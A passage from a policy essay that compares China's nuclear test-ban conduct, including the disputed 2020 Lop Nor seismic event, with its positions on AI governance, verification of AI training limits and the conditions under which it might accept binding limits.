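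The pair of signals is also ambiguous. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, which reprints part of a report from the journal *Science*, explains that two jolts close together can come from an underground explosion followed by a collapse, or from earthquakes. SWP favours the first explanation, in which case both signals should have come from the same spot, but the two positions Floyd published are about 60 kilometres apart. That distance is limited evidence against an explosion, because the positions of such faint events are very rough.

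For the same reason, nobody can be sure how close the events were to the test site. SWP places them beneath it, while Rusten, using the organisation's coordinates, places them more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. NORSAR said it could not locate them precisely.

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov looked for other events in the area. He used a computer to search the network's data from 21 to 23 June for signals resembling those of known past events. The search covered an area about the size of France and found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Only one was in the organisation's reviewed catalogue. Most of the 30 were in places already known for earthquakes or industrial activity, and their timing suggested that many came from open-pit mines. Kitov did not identify any of them as a test, though no analyst has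 yet checked the computer's list.

The one event in the catalogue is unrelated to the allegation. It had a magnitude of about 4 and occurred 80 minutes after the time Yeaw gave. CSIS puts it about 200 kilometres from the test site.

Kitov's results suggest that a faint tremor in this region on any given day is unremarkable. The American case therefore depends on the form of the signal, which somewhat resembles that of an explosion, and on whatever other evidence American intelligence may have. A secret test is a real possibility, but the public evidence does not establish that one took place.

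### China's denial

On 11 February a foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The same day Li Song, China's ambassador to the UN organisations in Vienna, said that Floyd's statement of 6 February fully demonstrated that the charge was groundless (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). The statement doesn't demonstrate this, because the network can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion that small.

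China has some reason to suspect American motives. DiNanno made the accusation directly after explaining what President Trump had meant by an order to resume testing. The accusation also resembles what Sha warned of in 1996, when he objected to letting the states with the best sensors choose what to reveal. The treaty's remedy for such disputes is an on-site inspection, but no one can demand one until the treaty takes effect, and China is one of the nine states preventing that by not ratifying it.

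A government cannot easily prove that it did not test, but China could have done more to try. SWP says China has given no convincing alternative explanation of the signals. When the Biden administration invited observers from the other nuclear-weapon states to the American test site in Nevada, China and Russia declined. Yeaw says China has also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States allows near its own site. Weitz suggests China could invite an international team to examine the site, but considers this unlikely.

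The diplomats denying the test may not know whether it happened. Zhao recalls that in 2019 the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry confidently told a conference that launch on warning would be incompatible with China's no-first-use policy. The official apparently did not know that China was pursuing a launch-on-warning capability. If the military kept that from him, it could also keep a very small test from the foreign ministry.

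### The argument over new tests

At the end of October 2025 President Trump announced he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions, but within days his energy secretary said the tests would not include any. President Putin nevertheless told his military to prepare options for testing, and his spokesman said Russia would follow if the United States tested. China said it would keep its moratorium and asked the United States to do the same.

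On 24 March 2026 DiNanno told a US Senate committee that officials were still working out how to carry out the order. He said that any test would be underground, and that holding back while China and Russia tested in secret "creates intolerable disadvantage to the United States". SWP notes that under a Clinton-era directive, a simple test would take six to ten months to prepare and a fully instrumented one two to three years.

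The two governments were meanwhile talking in private. On 24 September, the day Xi Jinping visited the White House, the Wall Street Journal revealed confidential talks about China's growing arsenal amid "doubts over Beijing's compliance", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). Williams (2026), citing the same report in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, adds that officials met on the sidelines of larger meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and that the Americans asked China to respond to the testing accusations.

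On 6 October CNN reported that the two sides had also discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities, including American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. The idea came from China, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), which summarises the report. A fuller account by the Chinese news site 观察者网, *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), says the officials also discussed test sites. It stresses that the contacts were informal, that Reuters could not confirm them, and that China still rejects three-way arms talks with the United States and Russia.

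If the report is right, China's position has softened somewhat since it turned down the trip to Nevada, though how much depends on what it would let visitors see. In March 2026 it showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing. A visit to Lop Nor would mean much more, but after six years it might not settle what happened in June 2020.

The United States is also trying to get better at recognising hidden tests. On 30 September it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada site to study the kind of muffled explosion it accuses China of carrying out. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) reports that scientists will use the data to improve their models for detecting nuclear explosions. The treaty allows the experiment because it was not nuclear.

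China used the thirtieth anniversary of its moratorium, on 29 July, to present itself as the steady party. The China Daily commentary calls the moratorium "an enduring element of China's nuclear policy" and repeats China's 1996 explanation that it was responding to states without nuclear weapons, so China is still addressing those states. The commentary also says that China has conducted the fewest tests of the five nuclear-weapon states, although by the usual count China and Britain have each conducted 45.

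### More warheads

Zhao cites American estimates that China had about 200 warheads in 2019 and 600 in 2025, an increase of nearly 70 a year. The forecast for 2030 is more than 1,000. SWP starts from a higher figure, 300, but also reaches 600, and it expects 1,500 by 2035. China is still far behind the United States, which has about 3,700 operational warheads.

The treaty does not restrict any of this, because it bans only nuclear explosions. DiNanno complained that China's arsenal has "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls". That is roughly true, but it is separate from his accusation about testing.

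The build-up weakens Jeffrey Lewis's argument that China gained security from the treaty, which depends on its leaders having thought a small force was enough. Zhao argues instead that China kept its arsenal small mainly because it was poor and technically behind, and that the military has met little resistance to its plans under Xi. If Zhao is right, the ban was easier to accept in 1996 because China could not afford a large arsenal anyway, and so gave up less by signing. Lewis could still be right about the leaders of the time, since Deng Xiaoping did cancel weapons that China was able to build.

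The growth also makes the moratorium harder to keep. For the first twenty years or so, China was modernising slowly and had warheads that suited its plans. It has now reportedly added lower-yield weapons for regional targets such as American bases, and its designers may want test data for them that China never collected. China has gone thirty years without a large test, and its restraint in the last few years is therefore more impressive than in the earlier ones.

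### Acceptance or postponement

The table compares China's record with what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| What China did | Standing | Tests completed | Economic and security gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held no large test for 30 years | Expected | Expected if its old designs were enough | Expected while the United States and Russia held back |
| Did not answer India's tests of 1998 with its own | Expected | Expected | Slightly surprising, as it had hoped to restrain India |
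| Never ratified | Surprising, especially after October 1999 | Not surprising, as it kept a way back | Expected while its rivals were not bound |
| Tripled its arsenal | Surprising, as it brings criticism | Possible only with good tested designs | Hard to square with contentment with a small force |
| Defended the ban in 2025 and 2026 | Expected | Slightly surprising, as it could learn most from new tests | Expected if it still values American restraint |

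The last row is some evidence that China is not impatient to test. Rusten and SWP both think that China would gain more than the United States or Russia from a general return to testing, and Trump's announcement gave it the best excuse in thirty years to prepare openly for testing, as Putin did. China instead voted for the treaty and urged the United States to keep its moratorium, though it might only be waiting for the Americans to test first and take the blame.

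China's public conduct looks most like conditional acceptance. It has kept the limit on large tests while the United States and Russia have done the same, and it has avoided any legal step that would bind it more tightly than them. Rusten thinks it extremely unlikely that China would be the first of the three to abandon its moratorium. China's response to an American test is much less certain.

### What a confirmed test would change

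Proof of the 2020 test would count against China's claim to have kept its promise, whatever the size of the explosion. In 1994 China wanted to ban every weapon test "which releases nuclear energy", while the other four nuclear-weapon states were asking for exceptions. Some people might say that China cannot violate a treaty that is not in force, as *Revelations of Chinese nuclear tests mark start of a new era*, in an Australian institute's publication The Strategist, points out, but China endorsed the joint statement of 2016.

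The size and purpose of any test would still matter. Michigan Public (2026) quotes Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment as saying there are "benign explanations" and "less benign explanations" for small tests. China might have been checking that a warhead would not go off in an accident, or working on new designs. SWP doubts the safety explanation because of the yield it infers, but allows that the event could have been an experiment that went wrong. A single accident or safety test would be a breach, but it would not show that China had resumed testing to develop weapons. The continuing series that Washington suggests would mean China had resumed testing in the only form it could hope to hide.

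Such a series of tests would most weaken the idea that China had all the test data it needed, at least for the arsenal it wanted by 2020. It would be weaker evidence about 1996, when China was planning a much smaller force. It would also be hard to reconcile with the security gains from the ban, because the American moratorium allows the United States to test again if another country does. China would have risked losing the restraint on its main rival for the sake of some fairly small experiments.

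If China has tested in secret since 1996, the explanation that it signed to protect its standing would survive in a narrower form. Johnston argued only that China wanted to avoid disapproval, not that it had come to believe in the ban, and a government with that motive has little reason to hold back where nobody can see. Secrecy would even be evidence that China still cared about disapproval. That concern would have kept its tests small, and therefore less useful, but would not have stopped them.

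If inspectors ever visited the area and found an innocent cause, that would be the best evidence so far that China accepted the limit itself as well as the appearance of one. It would mean that China had kept to a complete ban while tripling its arsenal, even though small tests might have helped its designers and would probably have escaped identification.

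## What China has agreed to and refused on AI

China has not accepted any binding limit on AI. Since 2023 it has signed several international declarations on AI, but none stops it from building or using a system it wants. Its most specific promise, made with the United States in November 2024, is that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other keeps that promise. At home, China has strict rules for its AI companies, mostly about what their products may tell the public.

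### Declarations on AI safety

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries. The declaration warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and its signatories resolved to work together to understand the risks. It gives developers of such models a particular responsibility to test them, but does not say which tests a model must pass or what should happen if it fails.

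China was more cautious at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. It took part but did not sign a statement in which 27 countries and the EU said they would try to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe without safeguards. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among 16 companies that promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

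In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement calling for inclusive, sustainable and safe AI. About 60 countries signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement does not call for any limits, so China gave up nothing by signing and could look more cooperative than the United States. China's vote for the UN's test ban resolution in October 2025 had much the same effect.

China has no part in the first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council's members negotiated it with the United States and several other countries. Although the treaty is binding, it lets governments exempt national security activities.

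### Nuclear decisions and autonomous weapons

A separate series of summits deals with military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a general call for responsible use. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action". According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the blueprint, but China did not, even though it was only a non-binding political promise.

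Two months later, in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to a similar-sounding statement. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the White House text, which affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from CNAS, a Washington research institute. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had long resisted saying this in public.

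The Seoul blueprint asks for human control over nuclear decisions and the steps that inform them and carry them out, while the Lima statement covers only the decisions. Under the Lima wording, China could let AI judge whether a radar signal is an incoming missile, as long as a person then decided what to do. That freedom may be valuable to a country working on launch on warning, which leaves its leaders only minutes to decide. The narrower wording may be one reason China accepted the Lima text. China may also have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, as an equal, rather than at a conference run by American allies.

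The Lima statement probably did not change anyone's plans. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it did not come from a fear that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and called it "a good place to start" (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024).

China and the United States declined to sign the declaration at the third summit on military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), an opinion piece, counts 35 signatories and says none of them has the computing power to cause a global catastrophe. Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department led China's delegation and explained the country's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military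 AI Responsibility Declaration*.

China supports only a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. Since 2018 it has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. According to Breaking Defense, China counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off once it has started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would hardly change any army's plans. In November 2023 a UN committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and China was one of eight countries that abstained. Similarly, China supports the aim of a landmine treaty but will not join it.

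### China's own proposals

In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. In July 2025 China published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters.

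The action plan is mostly about spreading AI. It calls for more computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source software and help for poorer countries. It also recommends safety measures: sorting AI systems by risk, testing them, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. A binding limit would need most of these safety measures, but the plan does not oblige anyone to adopt them.

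The proposed organisation has the same emphasis. China described the organisation's tasks as cooperation on innovation, closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinating rules and technical standards, but did not include inspecting members' AI systems.

### The talks with the United States in 2026

China and the United States first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. The talks became more regular in 2026, when Xi and President Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

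At the Washington summit, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the days before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

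Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what either country may build. They could still be useful, because governments that suspect each other may mistake an accident for an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

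The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI throughout. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to be cautious about Washington's accounts of what China has agreed to.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

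In China's account, published by the state news agency Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to more in private, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has published a text or explained how the understanding would work.

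BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders also agreed to set basic guardrails for AI safety. But on the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So in late 2026 there was no American treaty proposal for China to refuse.

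Britain may propose a more demanding text to both countries. On 30 November the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. China could easily endorse human oversight, which it already advocates. Agreeing to independent checks would go further than anything it has signed on AI. China does not appear to have responded publicly in the first few days after the announcement.

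The table sorts China's record by whether each item would restrict Chinese AI systems and whether other countries could check compliance. None of the items is legally binding.

| Date | Item | China's position | Would it restrict Chinese systems? | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Hague call on military AI | Endorsed | No | No |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | No | No |
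| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint on military AI | Refused | Yes, including in nuclear warning | No |
| November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Agreed | Yes, but only the final decision | No |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Signed | No | No |
| July 2025 | Action plan and new organisation | Proposed | No | No |
| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration on military AI | Refused, as did the United States | Somewhat | No |
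| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | No | Partly, since each side would know if the other stayed silent |
| November 2026 | Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Washington | Yes, if China confirms it | No |

China has readily signed general texts on AI but has twice refused texts about what armies may do with it. The exception is the Lima statement, a short text that says humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No Chinese leader is likely to want to hand that decision over to AI.

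### Rules for Chinese companies

China was one of the first countries to regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must register a service that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test their models, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. They also need a list of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

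The rules show that China will make its companies wait for permission, which American law generally does not require. But most of the standard is about content, beginning with anything that might undermine the political system. The 2023 rules also do not apply to research, or to models that a company or the army uses only internally. A lab could train an extremely powerful model without breaking them, as long as it did not offer it to the public.

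The government has also loosened its rules when they looked likely to hold companies back. Draft rules from April 2023 would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version, three months later, required companies only to take effective measures to improve the quality of that data. The government listed a general AI law in its plans in 2023 and 2024, but the national legislature left one out of its plans for 2025.

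More recent documents deal with the danger of losing control of AI. China published a safety framework in 2024 and expanded it in 2025 with principles against AI systems that "break loose", according to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). China issued a third version on 14 September 2026, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) emphasises its treatment of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The government is also writing rules to ensure users keep the final say over what their agents do. The frameworks consist of principles and recommended measures, so they are weaker than the 2023 rules, but they give Chinese officials terms to describe risks that a treaty might cover.

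### The Chinese arguments

The first principle in China's official statements is that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. Sha Zukang made a similar argument for peaceful nuclear explosions in 1996. The argument appeals to poorer countries, which fear that safety rules will leave AI in the hands of those who already have it. It is a little awkward for China, because Chinese companies are far ahead of those in poorer countries.

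China also objects to American export controls, which keep the most advanced AI chips out of the country. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy, and only with a licence. Washington tightened the controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Chinese officials call such controls coercive and say they turn AI into an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. If the United States proposes a limit on AI while withholding chips, Beijing can easily see the limit as another way to keep China behind.

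China's reaction to an American proposal in September 2026 illustrates this suspicion. In an essay, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", meaning slower development of the most advanced models, and said it would need China's cooperation. The essay also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. On 14 September China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only harm global governance, as Lim (2026) recounts in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. Lim thinks Beijing wants an equal role in setting the standards.

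The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes an industry analyst, Lian Jye Su, who said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and called AI a "core sovereignty capability". The plan China rejected came from one company and came with an insult to China's political system, so the rejection is only moderate evidence of how China would respond if a government offered equal limits on both countries.

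China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Every country has a seat there and developing countries are the majority, so China can expect more sympathy than at summits that Western governments organise. It can also present itself as the defender of multilateral rules while the United States rejects them. But a body with nearly 200 members may take years to agree on anything precise, and we can't infer from China's support for the UN what limits it would accept.

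The last principle is that AI must always remain under human control. Xi's words in Shenzhen repeat a phrase from the 2023 initiative almost exactly, so they were not a concession to Trump. The phrase doesn't specify how much control is enough, so a person who approves a hundred machine-selected targets an hour is arguably in control.

### Who in China wants stronger limits

Some of China's best-known scientists want firm international limits on AI. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing and proposed "red lines", including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan, who has led a government committee of experts on AI governance. They have access to officials, but the government has not adopted their red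 lines.

The security services also take the dangers seriously, for different reasons. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). A minister with those worries will probably want tighter control inside China, but he has less reason to want foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

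The officials and companies on the other side depend on AI spreading quickly for their success. In August 2025 the government set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027. Chinese companies have also won users around the world by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company cannot recall such a model once it is released, so a limit on dangerous capabilities could threaten this strategy. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that some analysts expected Beijing to tighten its rules as these models caught up with the best American ones.

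Most policymakers seem to fall between the two groups. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that they largely see AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers who hold this view will favour registration, testing and emergency plans, and see little need to stop building more capable systems.

The army's view is the hardest to establish. In the 1990s, people at China's weapons laboratories told American visitors what they feared from a test ban, and some of the scientists there later published on it. There is no comparable account of what Chinese commanders would refuse to give up in an agreement on AI. Wang (2026) wrote in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, before the May summit, that AI was increasingly important to armed forces around the world, but that the two countries might struggle to agree on its military use.

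## What could bring China to accept binding AI limits

China's promises on AI have so far required it to give up almost nothing, whereas in 1996 it gave up nuclear testing, which its weapons scientists wanted to continue. The circumstances of that decision suggest seven conditions for China to accept a binding AI limit. Because the conditions come mostly from one case, nobody can show that all seven are necessary, and how much each one matters depends on why China signed.

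| Condition | Explanation it rests on | Does it hold for AI in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The need behind the restricted activity is met, or has a substitute | Tests completed | No |
| The limit binds rivals equally and does not fix China in an inferior place | Security gains | Not while the United States withholds its best chips |
| Rivals stop first | Standing and security gains | No |
| Developing countries want the limit, and China would be alone in refusing it | Standing | No |
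| Checking is multilateral and intrudes little | Security gains, since inspections are a cost | Not yet |
| An agency in Beijing argues for the limit | Standing and gains, the foreign ministry's arguments in the 1990s | Partly |
| China can leave | Tests completed and security gains | Yes, since a treaty can easily allow it |

The test ban did not fully meet all of these conditions. It did not bind India, and China had to accept foreign intelligence as grounds for an inspection. China would presumably tolerate some shortcomings in an AI treaty too.

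### A need with no end in sight

Chinese designers tested in the 1990s to develop lighter warheads, and further tests were worth less once they had them. AI developers have no similar finishing point, because they can use a better model to write software, do research and help build the next one. Another training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model) therefore does not obviously become less valuable as models improve.

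AI also earns money, and private firms build most of it. The test ban put no company out of business, but a limit on AI would affect firms with customers and investors, and a government that expects growth from them. Even the safety framework China issued in September, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". It comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI standards.

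China's need might fade if AI progress stalled, but a limit would matter less by then. Negotiators could instead restrict something China does not need, or offer a substitute for what it gives up. The most discussed substitute is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. China would probably be interested. According to the Carnegie Endowment, at the first official US-China AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted.

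China could use the chips for the training runs it had promised not to do, so Washington would want reliable checks before selling them. Some also oppose such a deal in principle. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices and that export controls should not be up for negotiation.

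### Equal limits on unequal rivals

On 3 December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. Whether a limit would preserve that gap depends on how governments design the limit.

Suppose American companies have enough chips for a training run of ten units of computing, and Chinese companies have enough for four. A cap of four units would restrict the American companies but not, at first, the Chinese ones. A cap of ten would restrict neither today, but China would stay behind until it could buy more chips. Under a cap on training runs, the country that is behind can catch up to the cap if it can get the chips. The test ban gave China no such chance, because China could never collect the test data it lacked.

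In this respect an AI limit could suit China better than the test ban did, which is one reason some Americans oppose it. According to an analysis from NIPP, an American defence think tank, China is behind in models and hardware, so its "net advantage" is in slowing everyone else while it speeds up.

Chinese officials see the chip controls as the more immediate problem. TC260 lists them among the safety risks of AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The controls may also tighten. Fudan University notes that around the time of the May 2026 summit, a US House committee advanced a bill to align allied countries with US controls on chipmaking equipment.

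China's suspicion that a limit would keep it behind has a precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other. If the same holds for AI, agreement becomes more likely as China catches up, although the United States may then find it harder to accept a pause.

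In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire recommends maximum pressure through export controls rather than a trade. He expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and thinks nothing else can change its calculations. The test ban offers little evidence on whether this would work, because Washington never applied comparable pressure over testing. Japan froze its grants to China, but China carried out two more tests before it stopped.

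### Who would stop first

By early 1996 the other four nuclear-weapon states had all stopped testing, but no leading AI power has stopped anything comparable. When Xi and Trump met at the White House in September 2026, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials were privately discussing guardrails even as Trump rejected them in public.

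The United States had tested so often by 1992 that it could stop four years before China without falling behind. Its lead in AI is a matter of months, so even a short unilateral pause could erase that lead. A more realistic option is for both countries to pause on the same day, with each free to resume if the other does. The nuclear testing moratoria have worked roughly this way since 1996.

Opposition at home might slow American companies anyway. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) cites a poll in which roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres. Local opponents blocked or delayed about 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. But much of the concern is about electricity bills, and China would have no assurance that a slowdown of that kind would last. García Herrero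 thinks neither government intends to slow down.

### Whose disapproval would count

China paid attention to developing countries in 1995 and 1996, when most of them wanted nuclear testing to end. These countries now mainly want access to AI, and China is offering it. In July 2026 it set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments published at Stanford, Kendra Schaefer describes this as a bet that countries priced out of the best American models will prefer an alternative based in China. If China refused a cap on AI training now, few of these governments would be likely to object, and the United States would be refusing too.

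China's concern for its international standing may still have some effect. A former American official told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the Biden administration's proposal for talks "a cold shoulder". The official said Beijing changed its mind after realising that the world was looking to the two most powerful countries for leadership, and that talking had little downside. The official's side had pushed for the talks and may overrate its success. Even if the account is right, concern for standing got China to attend a meeting, which commits it to far less than accepting a limit would.

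Developing countries might press for a limit if it came with something they wanted, such as cheap access to models that comply with it. Similarly, the NPT offered countries without nuclear weapons help with nuclear power. A serious AI accident in a poorer country could also change developing countries' priorities.

Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia could also quote China's own words, as its critics did over nuclear testing. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Both statements appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which collects only encouraging statements because MIRI, an American institute, wants to stop the race to build superintelligence. If Brazil or Indonesia asked for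 a treaty requiring Zhang's "stop button", China would find the request harder to dismiss than an American one, provided the United States had already agreed.

### Checking an AI limit

Unlike a nuclear test, a training run doesn't shake the ground. But the largest runs need thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use a lot of power, so other countries can often find the buildings. They can't tell from outside, however, whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

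*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) reviews how inspectors and sensors have checked nuclear treaties, including the test bans. In Hatz's summary, AI might be no harder to check than some of the nuclear problems governments have already handled, if they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. The comparison has limits, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect than uranium, and a trained model, unlike a bomb, can be copied over the internet.

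Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. That substitute is awkward for China, which was still fighting over inspections in the test ban talks in August 1996, after it had settled or dropped most of its other demands.

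AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden, proposes an organisation modelled partly on the test ban's monitoring network. The organisation would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would routinely visit the biggest sites, and an unusual pattern of computation could trigger an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. China might like relying on shared data instead of American intelligence. It would probably dislike the automatic trigger, because in 1996 it insisted that inspections require a vote.

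*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a less ambitious agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let monitors follow it. This would prevent surprises without requiring either country to stop training. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint technical body would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match.

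Daley's main worry is that solving one problem makes another worse. Monitors who learn enough to confirm a declaration may also learn how quickly China can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. China would therefore restrict the data. That would leave doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement in Washington would use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps monitors catch cheating but also lets them infer more secrets from the same records.

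Sha Zukang's complaints about foreign intelligence in 1996 came from a similar fear. Daley suggests designing checks that reveal only whether a country is complying, and letting the inspected country see exactly what information leaves the building. No one has shown that this works against a determined state.

Fast detection matters more for AI limits than it did for the test ban. When seismologists detect a nuclear test a day later, other countries can still respond before the tester has built new weapons from the results, but monitors who find a forbidden AI model a day after someone has copied it are too late.

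A limit on computation would also weaken with time. If developers learned each year to get the same result from a third of the computation, then after two years a company at the limit could build a model that would once have required nine times the limit. Developers can also improve some models without a new training run by giving them more time to work on each question.

An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out ideas that the test ban's negotiators later used. Daley thinks AI researchers would have to work in much shorter cycles, and could start unofficially before governments agree on anything.

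China may accept some outside checks on its AI if the United Nations runs them. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report led by the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi and a Cambridge researcher for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. Its contributors complain that only a few countries take part in joint safety tests of the most advanced models, and want a UN-centred system open to more. But letting foreigners test a finished model is a much smaller step than letting them into a data centre.

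### Advocates in Beijing, and the way out

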